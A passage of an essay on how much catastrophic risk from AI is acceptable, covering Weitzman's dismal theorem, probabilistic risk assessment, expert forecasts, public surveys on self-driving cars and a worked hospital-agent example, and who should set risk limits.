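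Extinction also can't be offset in the usual way. If a metro line has more deaths at its doors but an even larger drop in collision deaths, passengers as a group are better off. If a technology saves 10,000 lives a year and then kills everyone, nobody is left to benefit. A defender of offsetting could reply that every risky decision looks bad after the worst has happened, and that it should be judged beforehand by whether it lowers the total risk. This reply is strongest when the technology reduces another extinction risk, for example if AI helped stop a pandemic that would have killed everyone. It is weaker when the benefit is money, convenience or even lives saved from ordinary dangers, because extinction also prevents all later generations from existing, which Ord and colleagues suggest may be the greatest part of the loss.

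### Weitzman's theorem and Nordhaus's reply

Economists have had a closely related argument about climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman presented what he called a dismal theorem. Under certain assumptions, the expected benefit of preventing a catastrophe has no upper bound, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis can't determine how much to spend.

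Scientists have to estimate from a few observations how widely the possible outcomes are spread, and their uncertainty about the spread makes the tail of the distribution heavier. Weitzman combined this with the standard assumption that an extra pound is worth more to a poor society than to a rich one. If a society's consumption is *c*, the extra pound is worth 1 ÷ *c*^*η*, where *η* measures aversion to risk. This value grows without limit as *c* approaches zero.

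Whether the *average* value is infinite depends on how quickly the probability of ruin shrinks. In a simplified version, suppose that the probability density of very low consumption is proportional to *c*^*k*. The average then includes the sum, over all levels of consumption down to zero, of

*c*^*k* × 1/*c*^*η* = *c*^(*k* − *η*)

That sum is infinite whenever *η* is at least *k* + 1. With *η* = 2, it is infinite if *k* is 1 and finite if *k* is 1.5. No data could show which of those values is correct, because *k* describes disasters that have never happened.

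William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the value of avoiding ruin grows without limit. The second assumption implies that a society would give up nearly everything to remove even a tiny chance of ruin, which no society does for asteroids. He also argued that people can learn as a danger develops and change course before the worst happens.

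Nordhaus seems right that the answer need not be infinite. As in the ALARP calculation, giving civilisation a finite value removes the infinity, but the amount worth spending then depends on that value and on the assumed shape of the tail. Nordhaus's reply does not refute Weitzman's more modest point that the worst and least understood cases can dominate the calculation. The possibility of changing course is also less reassuring for AI than for the climate, because the climate changes over decades, while capable AI models now appear every few weeks.

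### Building an estimate from its parts

Regulators have to make decisions about AI even when they lack good numbers, and refusing to compare risks is also a decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point with the Challenger space shuttle. The engineers who warned against its launch had no large statistical trials to rely on. Probabilities in risk management are often imprecise, contested and drawn from experts' judgement, but there is no alternative to using them.

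The main method for getting such probabilities is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which aerospace engineers developed during the Apollo programme and nuclear engineers use to estimate the chance of core damage. They break an accident into steps, estimate each step, and combine the results. The hospital's engineers could have arrived at their 1 in 1,000 like this:

- A corrupted update reaches the drug database: 1 in 20 a year.
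- The automatic check misses it: 1 in 10.
- Staff fail to notice before the wrong doses reach patients: 1 in 5.

1/20 × 1/10 × 1/5 = 1/1,000

Each step is easier to investigate than the whole sequence. The hospital may have records of corrupted updates, and it can test the automatic check by feeding it bad data. But multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. If the errors that get past the automatic check are always ones that staff would also miss, the last step is certain and the total probability becomes 1 in 200.

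Errors in the steps also multiply. If each of the three figures could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, the true chance could be anywhere from 1 in 37 to 1 in 27,000. The extremes require all three errors to be in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a combined error of about a factor of 7 in either direction is more typical.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain that the usual methods need changing because engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers never listed. The framework therefore has assessors systematically examine a system's abilities, knowledge and available tools, then trace how each could lead to harm in society. Assessors place likelihood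 and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind every choice. A workbook combines the results into a report card of absolute risk.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, similarly insist that scenarios be combined with estimates. Trade-offs can't be weighed without estimates, but estimates made without scenarios may leave out whole routes to harm. Touzet and colleagues propose that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

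For steps without data, researchers collect estimates from experts in a structured way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has each expert give a best guess and a confidence interval for every step, at several levels of AI ability. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again, and the researchers combine the second-round estimates. This can reduce overconfidence, but it takes many hours of work from experts, who are scarce. The cybersecurity project in *Toward Quantitative Modeling* used human experts for only one of its models, on ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. For the others, it used language models to simulate experts, even though language models tend to make the same errors as one another.

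The objection about flawed arguments still applies, because a careful risk model can omit the scenario that eventually happens. But critics can see which step of the risk model they disagree with, whereas a bare statement that an AI model is "low risk" gives them nothing to check.

### What experts and forecasters expect

Several groups have published estimates for AI as a whole. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk over five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities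 such as deception or weapons design. Even with practical safeguards in place, they put all 24 above 5%.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction) to estimate the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. Experts gave separate estimates for a future in which AI remains a capable assistant and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030.

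| Median expert's estimate | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The two panels' estimates are hard to reconcile. If the 18 risks in the first survey were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower. But experts and superforecasters in the second survey gave no more than a one-in-four chance, by 2031, of an AI-driven event that kills just 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The first survey counts some harms that the second doesn't, such as damage to democratic norms, but the gap still suggests that a survey's wording and format affect the answers a good deal. Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

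Averages can also hide disagreement within a group. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The mean was 16.2% because some gave much higher answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% on a similar question, which the audience at a Harvard event answered before it began. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, and the wording was slightly different.

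### Comparing the estimates with the limits

Most limits apply to a single year. Spreading the forecasts for 2030 evenly over the time remaining gives a yearly chance of about 1 in 5,700 with slow progress and about 1 in 460 with rapid progress, a difference of about a factor of 12.

The proposed limits are much further apart. Taken literally, HSE's limit on individual risk would allow a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing everyone. A limit of a twentieth of the natural extinction risk would be between 1 in 280,000 and 1 in 17 million. HSE's F-N line, extended with slope −1 to 8 billion deaths, gives 1 in 800 billion, and Kent's strictest proposal for colliders was 1 in 10²². The loosest of these limits is 10¹⁸ times the strictest. So even a perfect forecast would leave most of the argument about AI catastrophe unresolved, because people would still disagree about how much risk to allow.

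Whether a rough estimate is good enough depends on how far it is from the limit. For an event that kills a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people, the F-N line allows a probability of 1 in 80 billion a year. The slow-progress forecast is 14 million times higher. Even if that forecast were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be 14,000 times the limit. Anyone who wants to argue that AI is safe enough must therefore dispute the limit or show that the forecasts are almost worthless.

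The forecasts are close enough to HSE's limit on individual risk, 1 in 10,000 a year, that errors in them could change whether the limit is met. If a catastrophe killed exactly a tenth of humanity, each person's yearly risk of dying in it would be a tenth of the catastrophe's yearly probability. That risk is 1 in 57,000 with slow AI progress, which is within the limit, and 1 in 4,600 with rapid progress, which exceeds it. The result therefore depends on how fast AI improves and on whether the catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity.

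Each of these forecasts covers all the AI systems in the world, but a regulator usually has to judge one. Dividing the total risk among developers would require knowing how much each model contributes, and the marginal risks of individual models may not add up to the total.

### Choices that need fewer numbers

Some comparisons don't depend on the total risk. Suppose the hospital can afford only one improvement. A better automatic check would miss 1 corrupted update in 20 instead of 1 in 10, which halves the chance of the shared fault. Extra staff training would lower the chance at the last step from 1 in 5 to 1 in 6, which reduces the chance of the fault by a sixth. The check is the better choice whether corrupted updates arrive once in 20 years or once in 2,000. The hospital needs the total risk only to decide whether the check is worth its price.

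AI developers can rank some releases in the same way. Suppose a company could offer the same model with the same filters either to vetted customers or to everyone. Every route to misuse by a vetted customer also exists in the public release, along with new ones, so public release carries at least as much risk of misuse. The company can conclude this without estimating any probabilities. It can't do so when each option blocks a different route. To rank a filter on biological questions against security that prevents theft of the model, it needs some idea of how likely each kind of attack is.

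Weighing a small chance of extinction against ordinary benefits requires far more precision. Suppose a medical AI would save 1,000 lives a year but add a 1-in-10-million yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people. That risk amounts to 800 expected deaths a year, slightly fewer than the lives saved. If the chance is one in a million, the expected deaths rise to 8,000 a year, far more than the lives saved. No scenario model or expert panel can reliably tell those two probabilities apart, and counting future generations would change the answer again. If a company uses such a calculation to justify a release, its conclusion depends on the probability it chose.

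Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilistic estimates with firm guarantees against events they consider unacceptable. Developers of advanced AI can offer few such guarantees because they can't fully explain how their models work, so Touzet and colleagues want more research into AI that engineers can verify is safe.

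The hospital can get a guarantee more easily, because ordinary software outside the model could limit the first stage of every update to 2,000 patients. If staff caught the shared fault at that stage, it would kill about 10 people. HSE's line, extended to accidents of that size, allows a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year. The agent would just meet that limit, even if the fault were still just as likely.

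## Whose acceptance counts

Every reference point depends on some claim about which risks people accept. Some researchers infer this from what people already do, while others ask them. Both methods leave open the political question of whose behaviour or answers count.

### Inferring acceptance from behaviour

In a 1969 paper, the engineer Chauncey Starr used American accident statistics to estimate acceptable risk. He assumed that the risks people had lived with showed what they would accept, and that these preferences were stable enough to guide later decisions. Otway and Cohen (1975) quote his main results in *Revealed Preferences*. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. Acceptable risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would justify about eight times the risk. People also seemed to judge other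 risks against the death rate from disease.

Very roughly, these results would allow a chosen risk close to the background death rate of 1 in 100 a year, and an imposed risk of about 1 in 100,000. The hospital agent's risk of 1.5 in 100,000 would be slightly too high for patients who had no choice, but more than 600 times lower than necessary for patients who had chosen it. HSE makes a similar but much smaller distinction, with an upper limit for workers only ten times its limit for the public.

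Otway and Cohen tried to reproduce the results from Starr's data, and mostly couldn't. Starr had treated miners' whole wages as payment for danger. After subtracting the $2 an hour that miners earned for basic work, Otway and Cohen found that risk rose roughly in line with pay, not with its third power. The best fit was a power of 1.8 for voluntary activities in general and a sixth power for involuntary ones, though the involuntary curve was based on just three data points. Doubling the benefit would therefore justify about 3.5 times the risk on the voluntary curve and 64 times on the involuntary one. The two curves also cross, so no single ratio such as 1,000 separates them. Otway and Cohen agreed that people care about control and about being able to avoid a risk, but considered any number for this speculative. They added that Starr had included proper caveats, which people who cited him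 often left out.

A newspaper column, *Atomic Risk Hard to Rate In Terms of Electrocution*, describes how Starr applied the method to nuclear power. He counted four deaths a year for each large conventional power station and used that as the criterion for a nuclear one. A nuclear plant would meet this criterion even if it had a radiation accident causing 10 fatal cancers every 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 years. Few people living near the plant would agree that they had accepted such accidents that often.

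Another weakness of the method, which GAMAB shares, is that it treats putting up with a risk as accepting it. A miner may take a dangerous job because the town has no other work. People also rarely know the true risk when they choose.

### Asking people instead

In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and how much risk would be acceptable for each. The researchers also studied nine attributes of the risks, such as how new they were and whether people took them voluntarily.

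Respondents generally thought current risks were too high, which contradicts the idea that society has already found an acceptable balance. They saw little systematic relationship between the current risks of the 30 items and their benefits. But the risks they would have accepted rose with the benefits, so they shared Starr's view that a larger benefit can justify a larger risk.

The nine attributes reduced to two dimensions, usually called dread and unfamiliarity. Risks rate highest on dread when people can't control them and they could kill many at once, and highest on unfamiliarity when they are new and poorly understood. Both dimensions helped to predict how much risk people would accept for a given benefit. The hospital agent would probably rate high on both because of its shared fault, so patients might want it to be safer than the staff even if they valued its work as much as the staff's.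 Seventy-six members of one organisation can't represent the public, but later studies of driverless cars had similar results.

### How much safer than a human driver

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. Half considered human drivers and half self-driving cars. Each person rated a series of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, on a scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". The researchers compared the two kinds of car by fitting a curve to the share of people who accepted each risk. People wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, found nearly the same ratio in South Korea.

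| Road deaths per million people per year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rate | 85 | 188 |
| Rate that half would accept from human drivers | 10 | 2.1 |
| Rate that half would accept from self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |

If their answers are taken literally, half of the Chinese respondents would reject human driving until it became about 90 times safer. In practice, people tolerate more risk than they call acceptable because they need to travel. Respondents in both groups had the same reasons to name a low figure, so the ratio between the limits for self-driving and human-driven cars is probably more informative than either limit alone.

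Waymo's cars would meet this standard for injuries. By the company's figures, they are 5.6 times as safe as human drivers, and respondents wanted a ratio of 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China. The hospital agent would fail if patients wanted it to be four times as safe as the staff, because it could then cause only 1 death a year, and its ordinary errors alone cause 2.

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked Americans which cars they would ride in, not which cars the law should allow. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. One reason was that people overrated their own driving. The median respondent in one survey believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. People also held machines to a higher standard than human drivers. In a third study, respondents on average wanted a human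 driver to be safer than 68% of drivers, and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%.

In that study the researchers told half of the 1,925 participants that most people overrate their driving. These participants lowered their ratings of themselves by about 12 percentage points and demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars didn't change detectably. Overconfidence therefore can't be the whole explanation. Some of the demand is also reasonable, because careful drivers are safer than average.

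### What 84 people concluded after discussion

Surveys mostly record first reactions. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six British workshops in which 84 people heard from an expert, looked at accident figures and worked through driving scenarios. Drivers and non-drivers attended separate workshops, held in two cities of different sizes and a rural area. The share of participants who thought "careful and competent" driving was a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards.

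Part of this change came from how the organisers explained the phrase. Most participants rejected the average driver as too low a standard, and accepted the benchmark only after a graph showed them that it was higher. They still disagreed about how much higher. Some placed it at the best 5% of drivers, while one thought that half of all drivers already met it. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026), the phrase is also the legal benchmark for whether a human is driving safely. Participants may therefore have endorsed a stricter standard than the one the government will enforce.

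The workshops also showed that people judge human drivers differently depending on how they use the roads. Most drivers thought the majority of British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester agreed. They described frequent crashes and impatient drivers near their homes. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026) cites an earlier study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles more favourably than regular drivers did. A regulator who asks only future passengers would miss the views of people outside the car.

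### How much catastrophic risk people would accept

The survey that comes closest to asking how much catastrophic risk from AI people would accept covered 933 Australians in 2025. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. If delaying advanced AI by ten years would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, 80% would support the delay, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life.

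These answers show a strong preference for caution, but they don't set a limit on acceptable risk. People who would wait for the risk to fall to 0.5% haven't agreed to a 0.5% risk, and a regulator could hardly base a rule on a trade that divides the public in half. The "4,000 times" in Noetel's title is also weaker evidence than the survey itself. It implies about 600,000 deaths a year from AI, compared with about 150 from aviation, but the aviation figure comes from counting accidents, while the AI figure depends on experts' forecasts of catastrophe by 2100.

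Other polls measure worry. *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports that in an October 2025 Roy Morgan poll, a quarter of Australians said AI presents a risk of human extinction within 20 years. In a 2026 Lowy Institute poll, 64% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Neither result shows how much risk people would accept, since someone can believe a danger exists and still think it small enough to accept.

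### The case against following public opinion

The main objection to following public opinion is that delay also causes deaths, as RAND argued about driverless cars. Shariff and colleagues add that public reluctance could cause such a delay even if regulators approved the cars early. If the hospital's patients refused any agent less than four times as safe as the staff, the staff would keep handling renewals, and one more patient would die each year than if the present agent handled them.

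The public also pays more attention to new dangers than to familiar ones. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2018, but none of those deaths received as much attention as the one caused by a self-driving Uber. Many people don't know how dangerous human driving is. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports that 92% of a British sample underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on the roads in 2023. The average guess was less than half the official figure.

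Defenders of public judgement can accept all this and still distinguish factual mistakes from differences in values. A regulator should correct somebody who underestimates road deaths, but giving extra weight to imposed risks, or to accidents that kill a thousand people at once, is not a factual error. The British workshops partly test this, because participants saw the accident figures and most still wanted a higher standard than average driving.

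Fear of novelty doesn't fully explain the demand for safer machines either. In an experiment by Liu, Wang and Vincent, Chinese students imagined a taxi ride with either a human driver or an equally safe self-driving car. Lower trust in the car explained why they were less willing to accept its risk, but fear and dread did not. In principle, good evidence can change trust. Among the British participants, 35 of 84 chose independent certification or audits as the evidence they would trust most, while 16 chose real-world accident data.

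The argument about delay is also much weaker for catastrophic risks. Suppose a ten-year delay really would cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. The delay would then prevent

0.045 × 8 billion = 360 million expected deaths

To outweigh that, advanced AI would have to save more than 36 million lives a year for ten years, which is over half of the world's annual deaths. If a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity instead, the figure falls to 3.6 million a year, which very good medical AI might conceivably reach. The 80% who favoured the delay were therefore not obviously irrational. But the survey gave them the size of the reduction, and nobody knows whether waiting ten years would achieve it.

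### Benefits and risks that fall on different people

The hospital agent lowers expected deaths from 4 a year to 3, but some patients may still be worse off. Suppose again that half of the agent's ordinary fatal errors happen to the tenth of patients on especially dangerous drugs. The staff know these drugs are dangerous and take more care with them.

| Expected deaths per year | Staff | Agent |
|---|---|---|
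| 20,000 patients on dangerous drugs | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| The other 180,000 patients | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Total | 4 | 3 |

The agent more than doubles the risk for the smaller group. If all the patients voted according to their own risk, 90% would support the agent. A majority vote therefore doesn't protect a minority who bear more of the risk, and neither does any reference point that uses only the total. The hospital could avoid the problem by leaving the dangerous drugs to the staff.

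The people who choose the baseline may gain from the choice. The agent passes when compared with the hospital's staff but fails when compared with the older software. If the hospital's managers expect to save money on salaries, they have a reason to prefer the comparison with staff, and the company selling the agent has an even stronger reason. Patients bear the risk but may not know that anyone chose a baseline.

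The hospital could let patients choose between the agent and a pharmacist. This would turn an imposed risk into a chosen one, as long as patients understood the difference and the hospital kept enough pharmacists. Nobody can opt out of a pandemic or a loss of control over AI, so individual consent can't justify those risks.

Many people exposed to a catastrophic risk live outside the country that regulates the developer. If a release could kill everyone, an American regulator who counted only Americans would ignore 96% of the expected deaths. The Australians in Noetel's survey could die in a catastrophe but have no vote on the rules for American or Chinese developers.

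Future generations can't answer a survey or vote, so people alive now have to decide for them, and those people may benefit from the technology without bearing its later risks. Counting future generations lowered Kent's proposed risk limit for particle colliders by a factor of about 10 million.

### Who should choose

Developers now make much of the choice, because the EU code and New York's law let each company define its own criteria or thresholds. They know their systems best and can revise a standard quickly when the technology changes, but a looser standard saves them money. Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, argue that any list of AI risks reflects human choices about what to name and measure, and that companies' lists often serve the companies' own operational needs. No participant in the British workshops suggested that private companies should set the standard. Only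 23% of the Australians in Noetel's survey trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. A company can add internal checks, as Anthropic does when it requires extra approval for some marginal-risk arguments, but the people who do the checking still work for or oversee the company that gains from a looser standard.

Courts are more independent, and an injured patient can go to one without waiting for a government to write rules. A standard set by a court can also last. The gross disproportion test came from a dispute about a single mine road, and HSE still applies it to whole industries. But courts usually decide after someone has been harmed, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe. They also hear the parties to one case, so a patient's lawyer may persuade a judge that the agent needed another safeguard, while nobody speaks for the patients who would have died during the delay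 that safeguard would have caused.

A citizens' panel can include people whom the other bodies overlook, such as non-drivers or patients on dangerous drugs. The British participants gave clear answers about whether the average driver was good enough and who should check the cars. They found it much easier to describe good driving than to discuss accident rates, and few knew the statistics. A similar panel could probably decide whether to compare the hospital's agent with its staff or its older software, but would struggle to choose between a limit of 1 in 10,000 and one of 1 in a million. Voters can't remove the panel's members, who also depend on the organisers for information.

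A regulator has the staff to work out such numbers, and it answers to an elected government. HSE's limit for major accidents, for example, rests on the decision ministers made about Canvey Island. But regulators hear mostly from organised groups. The British government received 80 responses to its call for evidence on driverless cars, according to *Automated vehicles*. Organisations sent 65 of them, including nine from insurers and seven from vehicle developers or manufacturers, but none came from disability groups.

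Governments can also act without stating any reference point. In June 2026 an American export control directive led Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. Domino and Weedon note that officials, who later lifted the restrictions, cited national security but gave no clear process or standard of evidence. Anthropic therefore couldn't have known in advance how much risk the government would accept, and the public couldn't judge whether the decision was right.

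A regulator could reduce both problems by consulting a panel and then publishing its reference point before judging any system. For the hospital, the panel might insist that no group of patients end up worse off. The regulator could turn that demand into a limit for patients taking dangerous drugs and set a separate limit for the shared fault. If the hospital ignored either limit, patients could ask a court to enforce it.
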